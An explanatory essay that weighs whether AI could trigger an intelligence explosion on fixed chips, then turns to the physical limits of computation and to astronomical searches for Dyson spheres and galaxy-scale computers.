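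Most of the speedup in their model comes at the moment AI takes over the research. They assume that 30 equally able AI systems replace each human researcher and that each thinks 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much thinking, but they expect software progress to become only 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, because the extra researchers get no extra compute. They estimate that software has supplied about half of recent AI progress, so software progress at eight times its old pace would produce about four years' worth of AI progress in a year, even if it never accelerated further.

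Based on simulations, Davidson and Houlden give a probability of about 60% that software alone would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about 40% that it would do so within four months. For ten years of progress, the probabilities are about 20% and 10%. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, and the first version of ChatGPT. The simulations start when AI already matches human researchers, so another advance of that size would take it well beyond them.

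Chan and colleagues calculate a much sharper acceleration, in which the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half. They use estimates in which doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. A team seems unlikely to become more productive per person simply by getting larger, so the estimates probably attribute to researchers some progress that came from growing compute. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this bias. Their tenfold figure is probably too high for a world with fixed chips.

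Training also causes delay. The largest runs take three months or more, so a model that has to train each successor from scratch cannot produce a new generation every week. Forethought suggests that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to save time. If training became 30 times as efficient, they could make the run three times shorter and still use ten times as much effective compute. They could also keep improving an existing model after its main training. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which some software progress goes into shortening training runs, and their broad conclusions did not change.

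### Research needs experiments, and experiments need compute

A stronger objection is that ideas alone do not improve AI. Researchers have to train models to find out which ideas work, and this takes compute. With a fixed stock of chips, a million brilliant machine researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. They could plan their experiments better, but only up to a point. As the easy ideas ran out, each new discovery would take more experiments than the last.

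How serious this is depends on whether researchers and compute are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, as oil can for gas in heating a town. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, like lorries and drivers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is 2, a 1% rise in researchers' wages relative to the price of compute leads companies to use 2% more compute per researcher. Inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

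Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if the elasticity is above 1, machine researchers can make up for the lack of new chips, and an explosion depends on r as before. If it is below 1, research effort has a limit that adding more machine researchers cannot raise. Software progress could then explode only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. But in that case human researchers could have caused an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

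Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from the staff, wages, compute and chip prices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff in those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimate using raw compute is 2.58, which suggests that the companies were substituting compute for people. But the leading models were also growing, so an experiment on a model of nearly full size needed more and more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

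Neither estimate is reliable. The data set has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no data on how much compute most companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, although the second estimate is supposed to measure the effect of such experiments. The assumed ratio may also be far too low. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and experiments took the other 90%.

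### Some discoveries pay off only on bigger machines

Fixed chips could hold software back even if experiments took no compute, because some algorithms are much better than their rivals only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, compares the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Other improvements don't depend on scale in this way. For example, a newer method for adjusting a model during training gave about the same advantage at every scale.

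Developers got most of the transformer's benefit because they also had the compute to train large models. If the supply of compute had stopped growing in 2017, the transformer would have helped them less, so measuring only the largest models overstates how much it advanced software by itself. Estimates of r from the past decade are therefore probably too high for a world with fixed chips. Davidson and Houlden cut r from 3 to 1.7 to try to correct for this, but they based the cut on a single comparison of two estimates for image recognition.

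Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which better algorithms help only until they catch up with the available compute. After that, AI stops improving until someone buys more chips, no matter how many ideas the machines produce. If most future discoveries were like this, the hardware argument would be right that chips limit how far software could take an explosion, but wrong that they prevent one from starting.

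### Davidson's reply

Davidson answers the objection about experiments in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He first converts each elasticity into a speed limit, the fastest software could improve if an AI company had unlimited machine researchers but no new chips. The limits below assume that researchers and compute are about equally important to progress today. If companies are already short of compute, the true limits are lower.

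| Elasticity of substitution | Fastest possible software progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

A value of 0.7 comes from research on labour and capital in American manufacturing, and Epoch AI has used it to argue that a software explosion would soon fizzle out. Davidson thinks a limit as low as six is implausible, because an unlimited supply of excellent researchers could find better ideas, remove bugs before an experiment starts, stop failing experiments early and learn more from small models. Most of these savings have no equivalent in a factory. The manufacturing estimates also come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude.

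Davidson also points out that if better software makes training twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the frontier matter, and that the frontier moves up just as fast. Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade without slowing software progress.

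This is good evidence against the most pessimistic view, on which the number of such experiments strictly limits progress. It is weaker evidence on whether the elasticity is, say, 0.7 or 0.9. The leading companies probably also held a growing share of the world's compute, so the number of experiments they could run may have fallen less sharply than the worldwide number. And researchers can learn from small experiments only if the results carry over to large models, but the work on transformers shows that they don't always. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, but predicting how a known design will scale is easier than discovering which new design will scale best.

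Davidson gives even more weight to the fact that AI can improve in several ways, some of which don't need large experiments. For example, developers can build better tools around an existing model. Limited compute would stop an explosion only if it held back all these kinds of improvement.

His own best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. In that range, the shortage of compute makes little difference at first and becomes serious only when machines do about 100,000 times as much thinking as the human researchers did. Although he is one of the main proponents of a software explosion, he puts the chance that software alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold within a year at 10% to 40%, largely because of the shortage of compute.

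### How much does AI speed up AI research now?

Data from inside AI companies could eventually settle some of these questions. Chan and colleagues report, from Anthropic's own figures, that AI was writing more than 80% of the code the company approved by May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. The share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for its own programmers had grown a hundredfold in six months.

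None of these figures measures how much faster research has become. If AI did 26% of the work without taking any staff time, and people took as long as ever over the rest, total output would rise by only about a third, which illustrates Thorstad's bottleneck. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this problem by treating research tasks as complements. Better software can help either by letting each chip run more AI researchers or by reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. As long as some tasks are left to people, adding more AI researchers brings diminishing gains, so much depends on whether AI also learns to do the remaining tasks.

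Estimates of the overall speed-up come mainly from asking people. Cunningham and colleagues list a 2026 survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which respondents said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. People often misjudge how much AI speeds them up, and a controlled trial by METR in 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers slower, although the models have improved a great deal since.

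Cunningham and colleagues then ask how large the gains would have to be for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. AI companies' research effort and the efficiency of their algorithms have each roughly tripled every year. A tripling of efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For AI to keep progress going by itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort, so each point would have to make research about 15% more productive. The leading Claude model gained 16 points between February 2025 and the middle of 2026. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive over that period, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. The estimate based on METR's survey would be only 2% to 4%.

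By this calculation, the software loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself in mid-2026, though the threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting every kind of improvement. That figure alone would lower the threshold to about 7%, which a true gain of 9% would exceed. But research effort has probably also grown faster recently, which would raise the threshold again. Cunningham and colleagues think that the gain from each additional point is increasing, and that a self-sustaining acceleration is possible in the near future.

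Real companies are also not limited to a fixed stock of chips, because better AI brings in revenue and investment that they use to buy more compute. This helps most with experiments, which a fixed stock would limit the most. An explosion could therefore begin even if the software loop is slightly too weak to sustain itself, as long as enough new chips make up the difference.

Such an acceleration might still be narrow. Machines learn fastest where a computer can check their work, as in programming, mathematics and much of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think that in the near term, AI is more likely to improve faster in these areas than to improve equally fast at everything. The economy might then grow much as before, as Vinding expects, for some time after AI began improving itself rapidly.

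## How far away are the physical limits of computation?

The laws of physics limit how far an intelligence explosion can go. If that limit were only slightly above human ability, the explosion would end soon after it began.

The human brain shows that the limit is at least somewhat higher than that. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and humanity uses roughly 2 × 10^13 watts, enough to power a trillion machines as efficient as a brain. Physics therefore allows more than a hundred human-level machines per person on the energy people already produce. The least energy a calculation must use is a starting point for estimating how much more it allows.

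### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer has to give off heat whenever it erases information. An AND gate, for example, is a circuit that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If it outputs 0, the inputs may have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, and the gate keeps no record of which. But the basic laws of physics never merge two different states of the world into one. So, as the physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the missing information ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

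Landauer's limit is the least energy needed to erase one bit. It equals k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits.

To convert this into FLOP, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) counts the bits that an operation loses. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and produces 8, so it loses 8. Allowing for a few more lost in intermediate steps gives about 10 erasures per operation, which puts the limit at 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule.

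Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, among the best in wide use, do about 5 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second on about 1,200 watts, or 4 × 10^12 operations per joule. The limit is about seven million times higher, or nearly seven orders of magnitude. Davidson and colleagues start from a rounder 10^13 FLOP per joule and get a gap of 6.5 orders of magnitude. If chips keep doubling their efficiency every 2.7 years, they will take about 60 years to reach the limit.

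Ten erasures per operation is very optimistic for an ordinary chip, though. A multiplication passes through many gates, most of which erase information. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that even a very lean 4-bit multiplier switches about 30 transistors per operation. Each switch also uses at least ten times Landauer's minimum energy, because a weaker signal would be unreliable. Even ignoring the energy lost in the wires, this puts the best case at about 10^18 4-bit operations per joule, about five orders of magnitude better than today's chips. Engineers would have to stop erasing intermediate results to get closer to Landauer's limit.

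### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to steps that lose information. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses none, because you can always work out its input from its output. In principle, it can run without giving off any heat. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation using only reversible steps, which lose no information.

Lloyd gives the example of the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. It passes on the first two inputs unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the first two. Unlike an ordinary AND gate, the Toffoli gate loses no information, because it also passes on the original inputs. A reversible circuit can draw the energy for each step from a store such as a battery and return it afterwards.

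*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes reversible computing as the only way around Landauer's limit. Engineers have built reversible circuits that waste much less energy than ordinary ones, but they do this by moving charge gradually, which makes them slow, so a developer needs more of them to do the same work in the same time. Intermediate results also pile up in memory until the machine clears them by running part of the calculation backwards. Real machines make errors too, and correcting an error means erasing a bit, which dissipates energy. Nobody knows how much of the theoretical energy saving would remain in a practical machine.

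Landauer's limit also falls with temperature. Refrigerating a computer on Earth doesn't help, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the colder computer saves. But in deep space, where the background temperature is about 3 kelvins, a computer could in principle erase about a hundred times as many bits per joule as it could at room temperature.

### The room left in present silicon

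Today's processors are nearly all of a type called CMOS, and they will run into engineering limits well before Landauer's. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient this type of chip can become. They found that leakage should remain small and that most of the energy goes into switching transistors and charging the wires between them. The wires are the harder problem. A modern chip contains kilometres of wire, and the charge that each centimetre needs has barely changed since 2007. The energy that the wires use in one operation is

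capacitance per metre × average length of a wire × number of wires × voltage².

Ho and colleagues gave each of these quantities a plausible range and simulated many combinations of values. The voltage range, for example, was 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today.

Their central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, give or take a factor of about five. An ideal circuit needs about 16 times as much energy for a 16-bit operation as for a 4-bit one, so the limit for 16-bit arithmetic is about 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule. That is 207 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100. Blackwell chips are already about 1.5 times as efficient as the H100, which leaves room for a further improvement of roughly 140 times. At the recent pace, that improvement would take about 19 years.

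These limits also affect the price of computation. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If chips became free but no more efficient, computation would be only 11 times cheaper. If they also became 207 times as efficient, it would be about 2,300 times cheaper. At the recent rate of improvement in performance per dollar, that leaves room for another 20 to 30 years of progress, if manufacturers can build such chips. TSMC plans only slow gains in transistor density, which is a reason to doubt that they can.

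### The outermost limits

Lloyd calculated how fast a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, which he called the "ultimate laptop", could be if its designers had complete control over its matter. According to quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can carry out at most 2E/(πħ) operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If the laptop converted its whole mass into usable energy, it would have 9 × 10^16 joules and could do 5 × 10^50 operations a second. It could store about 10^31 bits.

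Nobody is likely to build a computer that reaches these limits. Its memory would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees. Even if it made only one error in every ten billion operations, correcting the errors would release 4 × 10^26 watts, about as much as the Sun emits.

Lloyd also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores a bit on each atomic nucleus. It could do about 10^40 operations a second, but hardly any of them could erase information. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10^19 watts of heat, well over a hundred times the power of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

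When Lloyd made these calculations, around 2000, an ordinary laptop was about forty orders of magnitude short of the ultimate one. If computers doubled in power every two years, they would close the gap in about 250 years, though Lloyd thought it "highly unlikely" that the trend would last.

A civilisation could also use more matter, but the accelerating expansion of the universe limits how much it can reach. Sufficiently distant galaxies are receding faster than light, so nothing sent from here can ever reach them. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman work out a limit by imagining a civilisation that sends out self-copying machines at nearly the speed of light. The machines turn all the matter they find into radiation and beam it home, where the civilisation can collect at most about 3.5 × 10^67 joules.

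An accelerating universe also has a lowest temperature, because its horizon gives off faint radiation. This sets a minimum energy for processing a bit. Dividing the total energy by that minimum gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits for the entire future. Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law cannot last more than 600 years for any civilisation, since going from one bit to 10^120 takes about 400 doublings at 18 months each.

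### Forethought's estimate of the room for growth

The ultimate laptop is too remote to be very informative about an explosion in this century. In what they call a "rough research note", Davidson and colleagues tried to estimate limits that technology might approach. They counted how many orders of magnitude each of the three feedback loops could add to effective compute.

| Source of growth | Room in orders of magnitude | Running total |
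|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 13 | 13 |
| Better chips | about 6 | 19 |
| More chips, using solar power on Earth | about 5 | 24 |
| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | about 9 | 33 |

The figure for chips comes from Landauer's limit, and reversible computing could raise it. For production on Earth, Davidson and colleagues estimated that AI used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could grow a hundredfold. They assumed that solar power could then increase humanity's energy supply 3,000-fold. That would take about a third of the sunlight that reaches the planet, so people would probably stop well short of it. AI has already used up some of the hundredfold increase, since the chips sold in the third quarter of 2025 alone need about 0.1% of the world's electricity.

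The software figure matters most for an explosion on existing chips, and it is also the most speculative. Davidson and colleagues began with an estimate that a human brain does about 10^24 FLOP while learning over a lifetime. They assumed that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10^29 FLOP. If GPT-6 were about as able as a person, it would have needed 100,000 times as much computation to learn. Software could therefore improve by at least five orders of magnitude before it matched the brain's efficiency.

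The brain is probably far from the best possible learner, too. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them nothing useful. Evolution found the brain's design by blind search and had to build it out of living cells. Davidson and colleagues estimate the room for improvement beyond the brain at 4 to 12 orders of magnitude. Adding this to the first five orders of magnitude gives 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

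### How much compute did GPT-6 use?

The assumption about GPT-6 extended an old pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI had used about 100 times as much training compute for each new generation of GPT as for the last. GPT-5 broke the pattern and probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found that extra training after the main run improved a model more cheaply than a bigger main run did.

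OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that it came from the company's largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) identifies these as Grace Blackwell chips. There seems to be no published FLOP figure, but if 100,000 of these chips ran for three months at 40% of their rated 8-bit speed, they did roughly 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. At that rate, a run of 10^29 FLOP would take about 16 years.

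Another estimate gives a similar figure. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says a 10^27 FLOP run would take at least 200,000 GPUs, at a time when the H100 was the standard chip. A Blackwell chip does about 2.5 times as much as an H100, so about 80,000 Blackwells would match 200,000 H100s.

Forethought's assumption was therefore probably too high by nearly two orders of magnitude. With 10^27 FLOP, GPT-6 is only three orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, which lowers the estimated room for software improvement from about 13 orders of magnitude to about 11. AI developers may still reach 10^29 FLOP around 2029 if the compute used for the largest training runs keeps growing fivefold a year. Revell reports that 400,000 more GPUs are on the way.

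The comparison with the brain also depends on how able GPT-6 is. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believes the company has reached AGI, according to Axios. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a test from November 2026 in which none of six models, including the updated GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its own employees. If GPT-6 is less able than a person, training a model that matches a person would take more compute, and the gap is larger than three orders of magnitude. Still, the range of 4 to 12 for improvements beyond the brain leaves much more uncertainty than the error about GPT-6.

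Eleven orders of magnitude from software alone is still equal to five or six of OpenAI's old hundredfold steps in compute. It is harder to say how much intelligence that would add, because on some problems more intelligence stops helping past a certain point. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) gives the example of checkers, which computers have solved completely, so a more intelligent player could not play it any better. Research in science and engineering is probably nowhere near that point.

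### Does growth have to end soon?

*The future of growth* (Vinding, 2017) uses physical limits to argue that growth will soon fall to almost nothing. Besides the limits on computation, it cites the physicist Tom Murphy's calculations about energy. If energy use grows by 2.3% a year, it rises tenfold every century. At that rate, people would have to cover the whole Earth with solar panels within 400 years and capture all of the Sun's output within about 1,350. After about 2,500 years they would need the output of every star in the galaxy, but they could not reach them all by then.

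Vinding infers that the fastest growth in human history must be close to the present and may already be over. The world economy grew by about 6% a year in the mid-1960s and about 3% when he wrote, even though it had doubled three times in between and earlier doublings had generally come with faster growth. He also thinks computing power probably improved fastest between about 1990 and 2005.

The evidence that growth has peaked is weak, as Vinding partly acknowledges. World population growth has fallen by more than half since the 1960s, which explains some of the economic slowdown. If growth is slower because the number of workers and researchers is rising more slowly, machines that can do their work could speed it up again. In computing, Epoch AI's figures show the supply of AI compute still growing far faster than Moore's law ever did. Most of that growth comes from spending, and the supply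 grew even faster in 2023, so the growth rate of AI hardware may have peaked. But AI progress also depends on software, so we can't tell from hardware alone whether it has peaked.

The main problem with the argument is that a limit on total growth doesn't determine how fast growth can happen. With the lower figure for software, Forethought's estimates leave room for about 31 orders of magnitude of growth, or roughly 100 doublings. At one doubling every two years, growth could continue for about 200 years. At one doubling a month, it would reach the same limit in less than nine years, and only this faster growth would be an intelligence explosion.

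Vinding accepts that growth could speed up before it ends. He cites Robin Hanson, who extrapolated from earlier jumps in the growth rate, such as the Industrial Revolution, and predicted that the world economy might one day double every week or two. If that happened, the economy would reach its limits within a century or two. The physical limits are compatible with both this forecast and a steady decline in the growth rate, so they give no reason to prefer either.

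A distant ceiling also need not slow growth much in the meantime. In the logistic curve, the standard model of limited growth, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already used. Something that has reached a millionth of its ceiling grows only a millionth more slowly than it would without one. At a tenth of the ceiling, it still grows at 90% of its original rate.

Software progress may slow down much earlier than that, because the easy improvements run out first. Suppose that r, the returns to software research, starts at 1.2 and falls evenly to zero over 11 orders of magnitude. It drops below 1 after less than two of them, and progress slows down from then on, with most of the possible improvement still left. But if the first doubling takes a month, the simple formula for a software explosion still implies that software becomes a thousand times as efficient within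 eight months and a million times as efficient in under three years. Limited compute for experiments would slow this down.

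## What would galactic-scale computation look like, and what have searches ruled out?

Forethought's estimate of the room for growth ends with machines that run on all of the Sun's energy. If another civilisation had built such machines, astronomers might be able to see them, because a computer that runs on starlight has to glow. The glow's total brightness depends on how much light the computer absorbs, and its wavelength depends on the computer's temperature. Astronomers have searched some wavelengths much more thoroughly than others.

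### Why a computer around a star must glow

A computer turns all the electricity it uses into heat. A laptop passes this heat to the air, but a machine in space can only radiate it away, usually as infrared light. Suppose a swarm of solar-powered computers surrounds a star and absorbs all its light. Once the swarm's temperature is steady, the swarm must radiate as much energy as the star does. More efficient computers would do more calculations with that energy, but the swarm would still radiate the same amount.

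In *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, the astronomer Jason Wright (2023) considers ways a swarm might avoid giving off waste heat. It cannot store the energy for long. The Sun gives off enough energy in about a week to blow the Earth apart, so any store would soon destroy itself. A civilisation could beam some energy away as radio waves or use it to make antimatter, but energy used for computing has already become heat.

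The temperature of the swarm follows from this balance. If it forms a shell of radius R that radiates only outwards, then

L = 4πR² × σ × T⁴,

where L is the star's output, T is the shell's temperature in kelvins and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10^-8. The Sun's output is 3.83 × 10^26 watts. A shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun has an area of 2.8 × 10^23 square metres, so each square metre must radiate about 1,360 watts. Dividing by σ and taking the fourth root gives 394 kelvins, or 121 °C.

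The shell's temperature falls with the square root of its radius, so quadrupling the radius halves the temperature. Cooling the shell from 394 to 30 kelvins, a factor of about 13, requires a radius about 170 times as large. A warm object glows most brightly at a wavelength of about 2,900 divided by its temperature, with the wavelength in micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) and the temperature in kelvins.

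| Radius of the shell, in Earth–Sun distances | Temperature | Brightest wavelength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 394 K | 7 micrometres |
| 1.7 | 300 K | 10 micrometres |
| 15 | 100 K | 29 micrometres |
| 170 | 30 K | 97 micrometres |
| 1,550 | 10 K | 290 micrometres |

Visible light ends at about 0.7 micrometres, so all of these shells would be dark to the eye. The first two would glow in the mid-infrared, where astronomers have searched most. The others would be brightest in the far infrared, which is harder to observe.

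### The best computer to build around a star

Wright also calculates how fast a shell could compute if it were as efficient as physics allows. The number of bits it could erase each second is

4/3 × L ÷ (k × T × ln 2) × (1 − T/T_star),

where T_star is the temperature of the star's surface. The middle of the formula divides the star's power by Landauer's limit. The bracket is the share of the starlight that a perfect engine could turn into useful work. The factor of 4/3 appears because radiation carries away a third more entropy, or disorder, per joule than heat that flows into a cooler object. For a shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun, the result is about 1.3 × 10^47 bits a second. At ten erasures per operation, that is roughly 10^46 FLOP per second.

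A colder shell could compute more with the same light, because Landauer's limit falls with temperature, but the gain is small for the extra material required. The 30-kelvin shell would compute only 14 times as fast as the 394-kelvin one, with about 30,000 times the area. For a large shell, doubling the material adds only about 20% to the computing speed. If collecting material takes any effort, Wright expects builders to prefer small, hot shells. Builders without enough material to surround the star would do best to place their machines as close to it as the machines can survive. The machines' waste heat might then come out in the near infrared, or even as visible light.

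Robert Bradbury popularised a different design, the Matrioshka brain, in which several shells surround a star and each runs on heat from the one inside it. Wright shows that if the computers operate at Landauer's limit, the outer shell alone could do as much computation as all the shells together.

This result doesn't hold for computers far above the limit, as today's chips are. If the number of operations per joule hardly depends on temperature, adding a second shell that reuses the first one's heat increases the total computation. By Wright's figures, five shells at temperatures from 1,000 down to 10 kelvins could together do about 3.6 times as much work as the star's output would allow if used only once. The outermost shell would still radiate the star's full output, but at 10 kelvins.

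Other authors also expect cold machines. Osmanov (2021), in *On the resolution of a weak Fermi paradox*, puts the right temperature at about 300 kelvins for a habitat and about 10 kelvins for high-performance computing. Lacki (2016), in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, argues that a civilisation with very thin solar collectors would have little reason to keep them warm. Wright's case for hot shells depends on how hard material is to obtain, and nobody knows how hard that would be for a civilisation able to take planets apart. A thorough search therefore has to cover the whole range of temperatures.

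### Galaxies full of warm shells

A civilisation that spread through its galaxy and built shells around most of the stars would make the galaxy dim in visible light and bright in the infrared. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) looked for such galaxies using WISE, a satellite that mapped the whole sky at 3.4, 4.6, 12 and 22 micrometres. WISE could make out the shapes of about 100,000 galaxies, roughly a thousand times as many as the only earlier search of this kind covered.

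Griffith and colleagues started with 202,851 objects that looked larger than a point at 12 micrometres. They removed faulty detections, crowded parts of the sky and objects with the colours of stars, and then inspected images of the remaining 75,846 by eye. They estimated how much of each galaxy's starlight could be emerging as waste heat at 100 to 600 kelvins. No galaxy could be turning more than 85% of its starlight into such heat, and only 50 were bright enough in the infrared to be turning more than 50% into it.

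The infrared from those 50 galaxies is probably natural, because dust also absorbs starlight and radiates it as infrared, especially in galaxies that are forming many stars. One of the 50 is Arp 220, a pair of merging galaxies full of dust and new stars. Dust is also the main reason the limit is not stricter. Waste heat equal to a few per cent of the starlight would stand out in an elliptical galaxy with hardly any dust, but Griffith and colleagues left such detailed limits for later work.

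Griffith and colleagues also looked at 1,732 sources of radio emission from hydrogen gas, in case some were galaxies whose stars a civilisation had hidden. None was dark in visible light and bright in the infrared. Among red spiral galaxies, which seem to be forming few new stars, they found five with more infrared light than expected, equal to between 17% and 26% of their starlight. Ordinary dust could explain these too, but the team listed them among its best candidates until someone could check.

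A galaxy could contain a huge number of Dyson spheres and still pass this test. According to star counts that Lacki cites, stars brighter than the Sun produce 90% to 97% of the Milky Way's light. A civilisation could therefore enclose all the other stars, which are the great majority, and capture only 3% to 10% of the light. The bright stars are much harder to enclose. Lacki estimates that a shell of habitats around a red giant, with walls as heavy as a building's, could need a thousand times the mass of Jupiter. Shells made of thin solar panels would need far less.

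### Galaxies behind a screen

Lacki searched for a more extreme kind of galaxy, in which a civilisation has filled the space between stars with artificial dust instead of enclosing stars one at a time. Each grain could carry a tiny computer, and AI systems could run on these computers because AI doesn't need warmth. Enough grains that worked as microwave-absorbing antennas would form an opaque screen around the whole galaxy. Lacki calls the result a blackbox. For a galaxy the size of the Milky Way, the screen would need a few million solar masses of metal or about 70,000 solar masses of ideal carbon nanotubes, and galaxies easily contain enough carbon.

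The screen would radiate all the energy of the stars from its surface. Because that surface would be so large, it would be only a kelvin or two warmer than the cosmic microwave background, the faint 2.7-kelvin radiation left over from the early universe. The Planck satellite was designed to measure tiny temperature differences in that background, so its maps already contained the data for a search.

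The extra microwaves from a blackbox would have a distinctive spectrum, with brightness rising with the square of the frequency at first and then more slowly. Lacki checked the objects that Planck had catalogued at 100 gigahertz, a wavelength of 3 millimetres, and none had this spectrum. That rules out enclosed galaxies like the Milky Way within about 2.3 billion light years, a region with some 3 million galaxies. It also rules out enclosed clusters of galaxies at much greater distances.

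From this and earlier searches, Lacki concluded that galaxy-spanning civilisations are so rare that they "basically do not exist" in the observable universe. The evidence is strong for completely enclosed galaxies but much weaker for other kinds, such as galaxies with only part of their light captured or galaxies full of separate shells at about 30 kelvins. Such shells would glow at wavelengths too long for WISE and would not form the single screen that Lacki looked for. They would also be hard to tell from natural dust, which is typically at around 20 kelvins in star-forming galaxies.

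### Stars in the Milky Way

Astronomers can see individual stars in the Milky Way, so they can look for a single Dyson sphere. Griffith and colleagues describe early searches. Jun Jugaku and Shiro Nishimura found no nearly complete Dyson sphere around any of 365 Sun-like stars within about 80 light years. Richard Carrigan examined 11,000 infrared sources from IRAS, an earlier satellite much less sensitive than WISE. The best matches were mostly dusty stars, either old or young, and only a few weak candidates remained.

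The largest search is Project Hephaistos, at Uppsala University in Sweden. In 2022 the project's Matías Suazo and colleagues set upper limits on how many stars out to about 16,000 light years have partial Dyson spheres. The limits were weak except for spheres that cover nearly all of their star, because many young stars are wrapped in dust. In 2024 they looked for individual candidates among about 5 million stars within 1,000 light years. They combined WISE data with visible and near-infrared measurements to look for stars that were brighter than expected at 12 and 22 micrometres and matched a model of a star inside a partial shell. They then removed stars that varied in brightness or showed other signs of youth.

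Seven candidates remained, all red dwarfs (small, dim stars). Debris from colliding planets can also produce strong infrared light, but the candidates were puzzling because astronomers had not seen so much of it around mature red dwarfs. In *Project Hephaistos*, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) measured the stars more carefully and found nothing else unusual about them.

The explanation seems to be distant galaxies that happen to lie behind the stars. WISE's images are blurred over about 6 arcseconds at a wavelength of 12 micrometres and 12 arcseconds at 22 micrometres (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), so a galaxy that appears a few arcseconds from a star merges with it into one spot. Some galaxies contain a huge black hole surrounded by hot dust, which makes them bright at these wavelengths and nearly invisible at shorter ones.

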